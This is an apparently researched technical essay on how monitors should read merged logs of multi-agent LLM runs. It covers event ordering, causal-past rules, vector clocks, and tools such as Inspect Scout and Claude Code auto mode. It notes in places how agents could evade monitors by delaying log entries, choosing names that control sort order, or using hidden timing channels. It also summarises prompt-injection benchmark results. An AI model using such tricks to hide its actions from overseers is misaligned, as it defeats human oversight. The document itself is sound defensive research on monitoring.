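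Swapping two emails to the same person leaves the same two messages in the mailbox, and both calls still return "sent". But if one email says "the new backup works" and the other says "please delete the old one", a recipient who gets the deletion request first may delete the old backup before learning that the new one works. Kovalenko and Redchych make a related point when they class sending an email as irreversible because people have read it. The recipient's knowledge is part of the state, although no log contains it. Emails to the same person should count as dependent unless their contents are clearly unrelated.

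When two agents each append a line to the same file, the order of the lines depends on which agent goes first, so strictly speaking the appends are dependent. If every line has its own timestamp and the order of lines in the file doesn't matter, the builder can compare the files as sets of lines and treat the appends as independent. This assumes that each append happens in one step. Many tools instead read the whole file, add a line and write everything back, and if both agents read before either writes, one line is lost. Testing the two orders would miss this, because each test lets one append finish before the other starts. The log should show an append by such a tool as two events, a read and a write.

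### When agents ask for the same thing at once

Whether two requests are independent can also depend on how the environment settles conflicts. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated agents that move on a grid. All the agents choose their moves from the same snapshot, so two agents can request the same cell even though each request is valid by itself.

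Chen and colleagues compared five rules for handling agents' requests. The sequential rule carries out the requests one by one. Joint rejection denies every request for a contested cell. The other three pick a winner by a fixed ranking, by random tickets or by rotating turns. In eight situations with six agents each, they tried all 720 orders of the requests under every rule, for a total of 28,800 trials.

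Under the sequential rule, the order changed where the agents ended up. Competition for a cell led to four outcomes, and a line of agents, each moving into the space left by the one ahead, led to six. Under each of the other rules, every situation had one outcome for a given set of tickets or turns. No rule let agents break the constraints on movement, so in these trials the order determined who got access but not whether the result was legal.

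Removing the effect of order can prevent agents from reaching their goals. When six agents had to pass through a doorway, only 31.25% reached their goals under joint rejection, compared with 89.58% under the sequential rule and 90.28% with random tickets. The proof that order doesn't matter also covers only the agents' positions, so their memories, for example, could still differ.

The log shown to a monitor should therefore include the settlement rule along with the requests. Under a sequential rule, competing requests are dependent, so the log should also contain the order in which the environment carried them out. With random tickets, the log must include the tickets, but the arrival order is irrelevant.

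These agents followed scripts. Chen and colleagues also examined 30 stored runs with language models, from which they could reconstruct 971 time steps. They found no valid competition for a cell in any of these steps, and changing the order of the requests never changed the positions. The scripted experiment shows how order can matter under a given rule, but not how often language-model agents get into such conflicts.

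### Concurrency errors in real frameworks

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* comes closer to the software that developers use. It gives formal definitions of four errors:

- *Stale generation*: an agent reads a value, another agent changes it while the first is still generating, and the first then commits work based on the old value.
- *Phantom tool*: an agent chooses a tool that disappears before the agent can call it.
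- *Causal cascade*: an agent's work survives although it rests on another agent's write that was later undone.
- *Tool-effect reordering*: the software carries out an agent's writes in a different order from the one in which the agent issued them.

The last definition covers any change of order, including a swap of independent writes, so a monitor would still have to check whether the reordered calls conflict.

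One experiment used LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, whose standard component for tool calls starts all the calls of a turn at once. The task was to set up a database in five steps, from creating it to sending it live traffic. The models issued several calls together in 33 turns, and in 24 of these the effects took place out of order. In some runs, live traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet. But the transcript listed the results in the order of the calls in all 33 turns, so a monitor that read only the transcript would have seen a correct sequence every time.

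The framework and the models' calls were real, but the tools were simulated and only waited for a set time. When all the tools took equally long, no reordering occurred. Reordering also depended on the model, since GPT-4o mini issued calls together in all 30 of its turns, Llama 3.2 in 3 of 30, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Running the calls one after another removed the problem.

Lost updates, in which one write silently erases another, also turned up in real software. In DeerFlow, an agent application from ByteDance, a to-do list vanished at the end of a run because a later step overwrote it with an empty value. The study reproduced this bug from the project's own code. It also tested Letta, a framework in which several agents can share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, four agents tried at the same time to add one step each to a shared plan, and 18 of the 24 additions were lost.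 A log of those agents' calls would contain all 24 additions in some order, but running them one at a time in any order would not have lost the 18.

Of 1,242 public logs from seven multi-agent frameworks, the study could convert 600 into a usable form, and none of those contained stale generation. Few of these runs had agents reading and writing the same data in a way that would allow the error. The study could produce it reliably in designs that let agents change shared data at the same time. There is no estimate of how often any of the four errors occurs in deployed systems, so a builder should check whether the agents share writable data before deciding how much effort to spend on reorderings.

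### Same outcome, different knowledge

Suppose one agent reads the shared notes and then deletes an old backup. Another agent writes in the notes that this backup is the only copy. Three orders are possible:

- warning, read, delete
- read, warning, delete
- read, delete, warning

In all three orders, the backup is gone and the warning is in the notes, so somebody who only wants to know what was lost can treat them as one case. But in the first order the agent deleted the backup after reading the warning, and in the other two it had no way of knowing about the warning. A monitor that has to decide whether the agent acted with bad intent or recklessly must distinguish the first order from the other two.

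Lyu and colleagues make the same distinction when they define a correct concurrent run. They require it to match some run in which the agents work one after another, both in the final state of every object and in what each agent saw at every read. The requirement about reads corresponds to the third condition for independence. The warning changes what the read returns, so the two events are dependent and the three orders form two classes.

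Equivalent interleavings therefore have the same outcome, and each agent goes through the same events with the same results, so it has the same information whenever it acts. The information is sure to be the same only if the log includes everything that reached the agent. A builder who drops the third condition gets fewer equivalence classes, which is fine for questions about damage but not about intent.

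A difference in what an agent knew may not matter if the agent would have made the same decision anyway. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* tested how often that is the case. For reads that its detector flagged as stale, the study gave the agent the newer value, kept the rest of its context unchanged and checked whether its decision changed. A reviewer agent changed its decision in all 43 cases. An engineer agent, which had a second source of information, did so in 18 of 33, and an editor agent that wrote text without relying on what it had read did so in none of 100. A language model judged most of these changes, and it agreed with a human on 59 of the 60 that both examined.

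Rerunning the events in a different order can show that the outcome would have been the same, but it doesn't change what an agent knew in the original run. An agent that never saw a warning did not disregard it, even if the rerun suggests that it would have.

The order of events can also affect one agent's knowledge but not another's. In the six-event run, A does and learns the same things in every interleaving, so the order of a2 and b1 is no evidence of what A meant to do. The monitor still needs that order to judge what B meant to do.

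## Deciding when a verdict should not depend on order

In the six-event run, the 15 leaking interleavings form one equivalence class and the 75 harmless ones form another. A monitor should give the same verdict on every interleaving in a class, and a monitor that does so is order-invariant. A language model can answer the same question differently on two tries, so its distribution of verdicts should be the same for every interleaving in a class. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) calls this form of the requirement decision noninterference.

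The argument for the requirement is short:

1. Equivalent interleavings describe the same run, with the same outcome and the same information for each agent.
2. A verdict is a claim about the run, such as "an agent leaked customer data".
3. So if verdicts on equivalent interleavings differ by more than chance, the cause is the presentation of the log and not anything the agents did.

This argument assumes that the builder has found all the dependent pairs and that the log is complete. It doesn't cover the few questions that are not about the run, such as whether the logging software wrote its records promptly. It also doesn't imply that every layout is equally easy to read. If a language model performs best with one layout, the builder can always use that one, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the order the lines arrived in.

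Builders can test a monitor against this requirement without labelled data. Either the run contained a leak or it didn't, so opposite verdicts on equivalent interleavings can't both be right. If a monitor flags 30% of a run's equivalent interleavings and clears the rest, it is wrong on at least 30% of them, whether or not there was a leak. When Bounite and Iklassov reordered the evidence about each of 98 proposed actions, six of seven language-model judges changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the actions. However, each judge saw the evidence for one action at a time, not the merged log of several agents.

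### Rules that need only one interleaving

Some questions about a run are phrased so that the correct answer is the same for every equivalent interleaving. A formal rule is trace-closed if equivalent sequences of events either all satisfy it or all violate it. If a program checks such a rule correctly on one interleaving, the result holds for every equivalent interleaving.

Since swaps of neighbouring independent events connect all the members of a class, a rule is trace-closed if no such swap ever changes its answer. Here are four rules for the six-event run:

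| Rule | Trace-closed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sends an email to an outside address | Yes | Swaps don't change which events occur |
| b1 comes before a2 | Yes | The two are dependent, so no permitted swap can reverse them |
| c1 comes before a1 | No | C's linter and A's read are independent, so a swap can reverse them |
| b2 does not come directly after b1 | No | C's events can move into or out of the gap |

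The last rule might come from a builder who wants a pause for review between reading data and sending it. C's formatter could satisfy the rule by accident if its line fell between the read and the send.

*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* shows how to build monitors for trace-closed rules. The builder writes the rule in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "after every search, a citation eventually follows". Statements in the note's logic refer to the set of events that have happened so far, rather than to positions in a sequence as in ordinary temporal logic. Once a1 and c1 have both happened, that set is the same whichever came first, so a formula gives the same result for both orders.

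An algorithm then turns the formula into a small program that reads one event at a time. After each event, the program reports that the rule holds however the run continues, that no continuation can satisfy it, or that it is too early to tell. The note proves that this verdict is the same for every sequence equivalent to the observed one.

Some earlier monitors also checked orders other than the observed one, but they still used rules about single sequences and raised an alarm if any equivalent interleaving matched. Their alarms don't depend on the layout either, but they can be raised for an order that the run doesn't establish. In the six-event run, such a monitor would report a match for "c1 before a1" and also for "a1 before c1".

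The note's method can produce very large monitors, whose size can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as a formula nests more "until" conditions inside each other. One of the paper's anonymous reviewers suggested writing an ordinary rule, running an existing algorithm that checks whether the rule is trace-closed, and then building an ordinary monitor, which would take less computation. This seems the better choice for most builders, whose rules are likely to be short. The note leaves implementation and testing to future work. The method also assumes a fixed list of independent actions, so actions that are independent only in some states have to count as dependent.

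These proofs cover programs built from formulas. A language model's answer to a trace-closed question may still depend on the layout of the log, so the builder has to test for this. If the question isn't trace-closed, even a perfect monitor would give different answers on some equivalent interleavings, so the builder should rewrite the question before testing the model.

### Rules about positions in the log

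*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a rule language for checking whether an agent followed a prescribed procedure. The language numbers the tool calls in a run and defines order by these numbers. "Before" holds if the first call to one tool has a lower number than the first call to another. "InOrder" holds if the listed tools are called in the given sequence, possibly with other calls in between. "WithinSteps" limits how many positions may separate two calls, and "next" refers to the following position.

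Each agent in the study works in a loop of thinking, calling a tool and reading the result, so the position of a call in its log usually means something. In a merged log of several agents, the position also depends on how the files were merged. This problem is older than language-model agents. In *Scalable Online Monitoring of Distributed Systems*, Basin, Gras and colleagues point out that rules written for a whole system need totally ordered observations, which distributed systems often can't provide.

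AgentLTL's compliance score shows how much a harmless swap could cost:

score = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules / total weight of all rules)

Elkoussy and Perez use six kinds of rules. They give a weight of 4 to rules about the whole sequence, 3 to rules about the order of a pair of calls, 3 to rules about the number of calls, 2 to rules about branching, and 1.5 and 1 to the two kinds of rules about arguments. Suppose a procedure has one rule of each kind, for a total weight of 14.5. If swapping two independent calls breaks both the sequence rule and the pair rule, the score falls from 1 to 1 − 7/14.5, or about 0.52, even though the outcome is the same.

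The benchmark results suggest that many violations of order did not make the answer wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15.3% of the checks on the whole sequence and 31.2% of those on pairs, but it passed 95.0% of the checks on call counts and 96.1% of those on exact arguments, and it gave the correct answer in 94.4% of runs. It seems to have mostly made the right calls in a different order. Elkoussy and Perez think that many of the violations arose because models batched sequential calls into parallel steps or skipped retrieval. The benchmark's tools are arithmetic functions, so a batch is harmless if no call in it needs another's result. The order score is a reasonable test of obedience, since the prompt prescribed the procedure, but it is less useful to a monitor that looks for harm because it counts harmless changes of schedule along with broken dependencies.

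A rule of the form "X before Y" makes sense when the two events are dependent, because dependent events occur in the same order in all equivalent interleavings. For example, "Back up the database before deleting it" is a sound rule even if two agents do the two jobs and never exchange a message. The events are dependent because a backup made after the deletion would be empty.

"Run the tests before merging the code" is less straightforward. Suppose the tests run on a fixed copy of the code, so that merging can't affect their result. If the merging agent waits for the test report, every interleaving puts the tests first, and the rule works. If it doesn't wait, the tests and the merge are concurrent and independent, and the log may list either first. Some interleavings then pass the rule and others fail it, but in all of them the agent merged without knowing the test results, which is what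 the rule's author wanted to prevent.

A better rule would require the merge to depend on a passing test. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a program that checks rules of this form before an agent's action takes effect. FORGE treats a run as a partial order and stores which events may have influenced which. Its rules use Datalog, a database language that can follow a chain of dependencies of any length. One rule blocks an email to an outside address if the email depends, directly or through other events, on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Another kind of rule allows a call only if the required approval is in the call's causal past.

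In the six-event run, a monitor applying a rule against outside emails that depend on customer data would trace b2 back to b1, a2 and a1, if the log links a2 to b1. Without that link, the monitor would find no customer data and allow the email. Moving C's lines can't affect the result, because the rule doesn't refer to positions.

### When the log leaves an important order open

Any two events in a merged log fall into one of three cases:

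| Case | Example | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|---|
| The order is irrelevant | a1 and c1 | Stay the same whichever comes first |
| The order matters and the log records it | a2 and b1, if the log has the text of b1 | Follow the recorded order |
| The order matters but is undetermined | a2 and b1, if the log lacks that text | Report that both orders are possible |

A monitor should judge a leaking sequence differently from a harmless one, even when the order of events is undetermined. But the final verdict on the log shouldn't depend on which of the two the merged file happens to show, because all 90 possible files contain the same evidence as long as the order of lines is an accident of merging.

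Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, worked out what such an answer can look like. Their monitor receives reports from several processes and has to find out whether some condition Φ ever held for the system as a whole. They distinguish two claims:

- *Possibly Φ*: in at least one execution consistent with the observations, Φ held at some point.
- *Definitely Φ*: in every execution consistent with the observations, Φ held at some point.

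To check these claims, the monitor arranges the possible states of the system in a grid with one axis per process. For subagents A and B, the point (*i*, *j*) means A has completed *i* events and B has completed *j*. An execution is a path from (0, 0) to (2, 2) in which one agent takes one step at a time. Customer data leaks exactly when A finishes writing before B starts reading, which means the path goes through (2, 0).

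One of the six paths through the grid reaches (2, 0), so a leak is possible. That proportion matches the 15 leaking interleavings out of 90. The leak is not definite, because B can read first, which leads to (0, 1), and no path leads from there to (2, 0). Including C's events would add a third axis and raise the number of points from 9 to 27 without changing either answer.

Evidence about the order removes points from the grid:

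| What the log shows | Points that remain | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the text of b1 | All nine | Possible but not certain |
| b1 returned A's summary | (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2) | Certain |
| b1 returned notes without the summary | All except (2, 0) | Impossible |

The last row assumes, as before, that nobody deleted the summary between a2 and b1.

For "possibly", the monitor needs to find only one point where Φ holds. For "definitely", it goes through the grid level by level, where a level contains all points with the same total number of completed events. At each level, it keeps only the points that a path can reach without passing through a point where Φ holds. If no points are left at some level, Φ must have held at some point in every execution.

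The grid has far fewer points than there are interleavings. Twenty subagents with two events each give about 3.5 billion points (3²⁰), compared with 8 × 10⁴¹ interleavings. But the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Cooper and Marzullo suggest that processes report only events that could affect Φ, which are a2 and b1 for the leak. Stoller, Unnikrishnan and Liu (2000) later made the search more efficient with the partial-order methods that model checkers use.

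The method needs a condition that is true or false at a single moment. "B read the notes after A wrote them" describes a sequence, so the builder can replace it with "A has finished and B has not started", which picks out the same runs. If a condition can't be replaced this way, the builder has to store more in each state, such as what each agent has read so far.

Cooper and Marzullo argue that "possibly" is useful by itself. If Φ describes an error, finding that it possibly held almost certainly reveals a bug, even if the error didn't occur this time. In the six-event run, the bug is that an agent that can send outside email can also read the notes where another agent stores customer data. The developer should fix this whether or not data leaked. The inference to future runs is a little weaker for language models than for ordinary programs, because B may have read harmless notes and might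 have refused to email them if they had contained customer data. A possible leak is also not enough to accuse B of having sent customer data.

A monitor that works during the run can settle the order instead of reasoning about it afterwards. Cooper and Marzullo describe a third claim, *currently Φ*. A process that is about to make Φ false must first notify the monitor and wait while the monitor collects the latest reports from the others. Here, B would have to stop just before reading the notes, and the monitor would check whether A had already written its summary. This takes little computation, but it delays the agents and may change what they do, for example if one times out.

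### Objections to the requirement

The order in which log lines arrive is sometimes evidence that a good monitor should react to, for example if one server handled both a2 and b1 and numbered them as it did so. Even the timing of independent events can be suspicious. If C's linter starts within a second of each time A reads a customer file, although the two agents have no known way to communicate, they may be using a hidden channel.

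However, a monitor can use this evidence without depending on the layout. If every event carries its own timestamp, the monitor can still find the pattern after somebody reorders the lines. For Bounite and Iklassov, what counts as content depends on the claim under test. If the claim is about timing, the times are content, and the monitor should receive them as data. Leaving them implicit in the layout is also risky because somebody may control the layout. Bounite and Iklassov treat the order of evidence as untrusted because whoever asks a judge to approve an action can choose that order. Similarly, an agent that can delay its own log entries could move them below another agent's.

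A more worrying objection is that invariance does harm if the builder is wrong about which events are independent. Suppose A writes a file that B reads under another name, and the builder doesn't know it is the same file. The builder will treat a2 and b1 as independent and expect one verdict on all 90 interleavings. If the monitor always reads a sequence in which B goes first, it will clear every run, including those with a leak. A monitor that reacted to order would have given different verdicts for different orders, which might have led someone to examine the pair.

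This is one more reason to treat doubtful pairs as dependent. Palumbo and colleagues do something similar in FORGE, which records that one event *may* depend on another. For example, it links each model output to every message in the model's history. They argue that extra links can only cause more blocking, while missing links hide part of the run from the policy.

A false causal link can block a harmless email under a rule that forbids emails influenced by sensitive data. But if a rule requires an approval in an action's causal past, a false link to an approval would let a forbidden action through. When it is unclear whether one event influenced another, a builder should therefore assume influence for rules that prohibit something and require proof of influence for rules that permit something.

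Caution can also stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. When they added FORGE to a defence that repeats the user's request, successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. That drop reflects the whole policy, not just unnecessary links, so it gives only a rough idea of how much such links can reduce task completion.

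A monitor that always answers "safe" is order-invariant but catches nothing. Elkoussy and Perez ran into the same problem with a rule that requires every file path and function name in an agent's answer to appear in something the agent has read. "I don't know" passes because it contains neither. When they told models to answer only from what they had read or else refuse, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, mostly because of refusals. Correct answers that passed made up only 3.4% of all answers.

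Invariance is therefore necessary for a good monitor but not sufficient. The builder also has to test swaps that change what happened. In one version of the six-event log, a2 comes before b1, and b1 returns the summary. In the other, b1 comes first and returns harmless notes. A good monitor flags the first version and clears the second, whereas a monitor that always answers "safe" clears both.

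## Choosing the order in which the monitor reads events

Even a monitor that reacts only to the swaps that matter has to read the events in some order. Suppose the six-event run happened in the order a1, c1, a2, b1, c2, b2, so customer data left the company. The subagents ran on three machines, and B's clock was three seconds slow. The notes have version numbers, so the builder can prove that b1 returned what a2 had written. But the monitor gets only the agent, the action and the file for each event.

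### Five layouts of one run

The simplest layout prints the records in the order they reached the log. A's machine sends its records in batches, and the record of a2 came in last:

```
A reads customers.csv
C runs the linter
B reads notes.md
C runs the formatter
B emails an outside address
A writes notes.md
```

The write appears three lines below the read that depended on it, so a monitor would probably conclude that B emailed old notes. Arrival order reliably shows only how the records travelled. This helps someone who suspects that an agent or a machine held records back, but arrival order is weak evidence of what the agents did.

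Sorting by timestamp gives a different picture:

```
:01  A reads customers.csv
:03  C runs the linter
:04  B reads notes.md
:05  A writes notes.md
:07  B emails an outside address
:08  C runs the formatter
```

B's slow clock has moved B's read from second 7 to second 4, just above A's write. The result is still misleading, and the timestamps make it look more trustworthy. With accurate clocks, this layout suits a person who wants to see pauses and overlaps. Honeycomb, for example, offers a timeline that shows prompts, tool calls and failures across several agents in the order they happened. But time order separates related events with everything that other agents did in between. If twenty agents each log one event per second and B reads A's summary a minute after A wrote it, about 1,200 lines separate the write from the read.

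A third option is to print one block per agent:

```
A reads customers.csv
A writes notes.md
B reads notes.md
B emails an outside address
C runs the linter
C runs the formatter
```

The leak is now easy to see, but only because A comes before B in the alphabet. With B's block on top, the write would again be three lines below the read. Blocks let the monitor follow one agent's work without interruption, but they also make it look as if each agent finished before the next started, and they can put related events far apart. If every agent has 5,000 lines, A writes on line 100 of its block, and B reads on line 200 of the block below, the two events are 5,100 lines apart.

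An order that follows causal edges avoids the dependence on names. The builder prints an event only after all its predecessors in the graph, and continues with an event that depends on the last one where possible:

```
1  A reads customers.csv
2  A writes notes.md
3  B reads notes.md (the version from line 2)
4  B emails an outside address
5  C runs the linter
6  C runs the formatter
```

The sequence happens to match the blocks, but renaming the agents could not move line 3 above line 2. The write and the read are next to each other here, but if ten subagents read the same notes, only one of the reads could come directly after the write, so the reference in line 3 is worth adding. Similarly, according to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the transcript-scanning tool Scout numbers messages so that the model can point to specific ones.

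This layout falsely suggests that C started after B finished. It can also make a dependency look like proof that one event caused the next, although an edge only shows that the first could have caused the second.

The shortest layout contains only the causal past of the action under judgment. For the email, that is the first four lines above. This layout omits C's work, which removes the false impression of when it took place. The write and the read stay together, and the email comes last. But a monitor that reads only these lines might infer that nothing else was going on, and it cannot detect, for example, that another agent was deleting the audit log at the time.

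The last two layouts depend on the graph being accurate. If the edge from a2 to b1 were missing, an order that follows the edges could put b1 before a2, and the causal past of the email would omit A's events.

### Cutting the blocks where agents affect each other

Following edges strictly can produce a text that jumps between agents on every line. A compromise is to keep runs of each agent's events together. The builder cuts an agent's log before every event with an incoming edge from another agent and after every event with an outgoing edge to another agent, then places each piece in the final order as a unit. The pieces can never depend on each other in a cycle, because edges between agents enter a piece only at its first event and leave it only at its last.

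Cutting the logs reveals the mistake in the Kubernetes incident that Lyu and colleagues measured, which left B's canary on a faulty image. Printing the two agents' logs as whole blocks hides it. The call results show that A scanned before B created the canary and that B read the image before A repaired it. These two constraints cut both logs in the middle, leaving four pieces of one event each. Any order that respects the constraints starts with the scan and the read and ends with the repair and the creation, so the monitor sees the canary end up on the faulty image.

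In the six-event run, by contrast, no cut separates a1 from a2 or b1 from b2. The monitor therefore reads three pieces, one per agent. A's piece appears above B's, and C's can appear anywhere.

### What happened and what an agent knew

The causal past is the only layout that shows what an agent could have known when it acted. A person needs this view to judge whether the agent acted recklessly. In Bollig's example, the Committer merged a code change before the message about a failed check reached it.

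An Orchestrator sends the change to two reviewers, a TestRunner and a Security agent, which work in parallel and may send updates after their first report. When a version is ready, the Orchestrator sends a merge proposal to the Committer. Sorted by sending time, the log could read:

```
TestRunner reports that the required tests passed
Orchestrator proposes the merge
TestRunner reports that a later check failed
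Committer merges
```

A monitor can use this log to find out whether faulty code was merged. To judge the Committer, it needs the causal past of the merge, meaning the events that could have influenced it. The third line is not one of those events, and without it the log shows that the Committer merged code after a passing test.

Bollig's Causal Past Logic lets a builder write rules about this second view. For an event *e* and an agent *B*, let last_B(*e*) be the latest event of *B* in the causal past of *e*. The logic has two ways to refer to it:

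- @B.x is the value that the variable *x* had at that event.
- @B(φ) is true if the condition φ held at that event, and false if *e*'s causal past contains no event of *B*.

There is also an operator S, for "since". φ S ψ means that ψ held at some event in an agent's own history and that φ has held at every event after it, up to and including the current one. The Committer's rule for the tests is then

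@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

and the rule for the security scan has the same form. The first half makes sure that the test result concerns the version in the proposal, since a pass for an older version shouldn't justify merging a new one. The second half requires a pass with no later failure that the Committer could know of. Whenever the TestRunner starts on a new version, it sets its status to "pending", so an old pass stops counting. In the example, the latest TestRunner event that the Committer can see is the pass, so the rule allows the merge.

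The rule refers to the TestRunner's own history because reports can reach the Committer out of order. If the TestRunner reports a pass and then a failure, but the failure report arrives first, a list of the Committer's incoming messages will end with the pass. Each message in Bollig's system carries the sender's latest information about every agent, along with the vector clock. The receiver updates its information about an agent only if the message contains something newer, so the late report of the pass cannot replace the failure.

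Bollig proves that each agent's monitor computes exactly what the rule's definition requires, whichever interleaving describes the run. The overhead is small for a few agents. With the four agents of the merge example, the monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17.0 kilobytes with 32.

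However, it is easy to ask about the wrong agent's history. Bollig had GPT-6 Astra write a rule for one agent to evaluate about another agent's past status. In one of three attempts, the model put the "since" operator in the wrong place, so the rule applied to the evaluating agent's own history. The model's own tests exposed the mistake. A person who asks a language-model monitor whether "the tests had passed before the merge" can create the same ambiguity by not specifying which agent's history to check.

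The causal past is also an upper limit on what a language-model agent knew. The agent may have known less, because many agents summarize or drop old messages during long runs to shorten their context. A warning received a thousand turns earlier is in the agent's causal past even if no trace of it was left in the context when the agent acted. If the log records when context was shortened, a monitor that judges intent should see those records too.

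### Judging a run before it ends

A live monitor has to reach a verdict while records are still coming in, so it has only a prefix of the log. That prefix can be misleading if it contains an event without its causes. In the arrival order above, the first five records include B's email but not A's write. A monitor that judged the run at this point would clear it, and A's write would arrive too late to change the verdict.

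The monitor should therefore judge only prefixes that contain the causes of all their events. Such a prefix is causally closed. With vector clocks, the monitor can enforce this by counting how many events of each agent it has accepted. It accepts a record from agent *i* with vector clock *V* if

- *V*[*i*] is exactly one more than the number of events it has accepted from *i*, and
- for every other agent *j*, *V*[*j*] is at most the number it has accepted from *j*.

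Otherwise, it sets the record aside and tries again later. In the example, the monitor accepts a1 and c1. Then b1 arrives with the clock (2, 1, 0), which means two of A's events came before it. The monitor has accepted only one, so it holds back b1. It accepts c2 and holds back b2. When a2 arrives, the monitor accepts it, then b1 and b2. The monitor therefore reads a1, c1, c2, a2, b1, b2, with the write directly above the read.

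If the monitor has to approve the email before B may send it, B must wait until the monitor receives a record from A's machine. That record could be lost, so the monitor needs a time limit, after which it can escalate the case to a human. Bollig's design avoids the wait because every message carries the necessary information, but this works only if the developer controls how the agents communicate.

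A causally closed prefix may still lack important events. The prefix that ends with the Committer's merge is causally closed even though it omits the failed check, because the failure didn't influence the merge. A monitor meant to keep faulty code from being merged, regardless of what information the Committer had, has to query the TestRunner for its current status.

### How existing tools divide the log

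Inspect Scout is an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Meridian Labs. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes using it to run "scanners" on transcripts, including one that checks for signs that a model knows it is being tested. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has built Scout into its own evaluation platform. The examples in METR's *Running Scout Scans* include scanners for agents that cheat on their tasks and agents that underperform on purpose.

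For runs with subagents, Scout can build a timeline, which is a tree of spans with one branch for each agent. A language model then answers the scanner's question about each span separately. A Claude Code session with a main agent and four subagents produces five answers. Meridian Labs describes several settings that determine what the model reads:

- *Depth* limits how far down the tree Scout goes. At depth 1 it scans only the main agent's conversation, which in the six-event run would show the instructions to A, B and C and their final reports, but none of their tool calls.
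- *Compaction* decides what happens when an agent has shortened its context. By default, Scout puts the full conversation back together, but it can also scan just the part after the last shortening.
- When Scout has to split a conversation that is too long for the scanning model's context window, it makes each piece small enough to fit within 80% of that window. For yes-or-no questions, a single "yes" from any piece counts as a "yes" for the whole span.

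The release notes up to version 0.4.31, which Meridian Labs (2026) published on 6 May, list a change to how Scout counts depth but still no way to combine answers across spans.

Scout also skips "utility" spans by default, meaning helpers that take a single turn under a different system prompt, such as a checker for shell commands. This keeps routine helpers from filling the results, but if another agent relied on a helper's approval, the builder has to add that helper back.

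Inspect, the UK AISI evaluation software on which Scout is built, recently gained live monitors called sentinels. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists two relevant additions from October. The sentinel now receives the running agent's own list of messages at every step, so its view is still that of one agent. The same code also prepares the steps for both a live run and a later replay from the log, which makes a live verdict easier to check afterwards because the replay shouldn't change the layout.

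Claude Code's auto mode also works agent by agent. In this mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user and blocks dangerous ones before they run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier checks a subagent's work at three points:

1. Before the subagent starts, the classifier reads the task description and can block the start.
2. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same rules as the main agent's. File reads and most edits in the project folder run without a check, while most shell commands and network requests go to the classifier.
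3. Once the subagent is done, the classifier looks over its actions and its closing report. The parent receives the report only after this check, with a security warning at the top if the classifier found a problem.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the checks at the start and the end. Inside a subagent's conversation, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task looks as if the user had authorized it. The classifier therefore has to judge the task while it is still recognizable as the main agent's own. The check at the end is needed because hostile text in a web page or file may take over a subagent that started with a harmless task. Since version 2.1.222, the classifier has also reviewed messages between agents before delivery, although the default rules allow messages between agents that work together in the same session.

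In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the tool calls, but not the results of the calls or any read-only lookups. For B's email, it would receive the main agent's instruction and the email, but not B's read of the notes or anything that A did. It might still block the email, because the call includes the email's text and the default rules forbid sending sensitive data to outside addresses. But if the text were a bare list of numbers, only the history would show that they came from a customer file. Anthropic accepts this loss to keep hostile text in tool results away from the classifier.

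Both tools leave the order of events across agents out of the monitor's input. This prevents errors from a bad merge of the logs, but it also means the tools cannot use the order of a2 and b1 when it is known.

### Ties and the bias of a fixed order

Any single text has to put concurrent events in some order. Suppose B's clock is only two seconds slow. Then b1 and a2 both have the timestamp second 5, and the sorting program's tie-breaking rule determines whether the monitor reads about a leak.

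One solution is a canonical order, which a fixed rule computes from the events themselves, for example by sorting ties by agent name. The same events then always produce the same text, regardless of the order they arrived in. But a fixed rule also breaks ties the same way every time, which can bias the monitor towards one answer. If the log doesn't determine the order of a2 and b1, sorting by name always puts A's write first. The monitor will then report a leak in every such run, but would report none if the agents were renamed so that b1 came first.

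Bounite and Iklassov found a strong bias of this kind in Agent Security Bench, a collection of tests in which an attacker tries to make an agent call a harmful tool. They varied the order of tools in a list that the agent reads, not the order of events in a monitor's log. In each of 400 cases, the agent had two harmless tools and one attacker's tool whose description contained a hidden instruction. The attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 118 cases when the tools were in reverse alphabetical order and in 193 when they were in alphabetical order. In 84 cases it succeeded only in alphabetical order, and in 9 only in reverse.

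Sorting the tools alphabetically made three of the seven models easier to attack, by 6.5 to 18.8 percentage points, while the other four changed by at most 2.5 points. This happened because the attacker's tools have names like DiagnosisManipulation, while the harmless ones have lowercase names with underscores. Computers usually sort capital letters before lowercase ones, so the attacker's tool always came first, and some models favour the first tool on a list. The choice of order also affected comparisons between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were 0.4 points apart in reverse order and 12.6 points apart in alphabetical order.

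Names in agent logs also follow patterns. A main agent may always be called "main", and its subagents may be numbered in the order they started. If an agent names its subagents or files and knows the sorting rule, it could choose names that control where they appear in the monitor's text.

Bounite and Iklassov's remedy is a keyed order. The evaluator draws a random key and uses HMAC, a standard cryptographic function, to derive a separate key for each case from the random key and the case's ID. The evaluator then applies HMAC to the case's key and each item's content to get a number for each item, and sorts the items by these numbers. The result looks like a random shuffle, but anyone with the random key can reproduce it. Arrival order has no effect, and no naming habit can reliably put one kind of item first.

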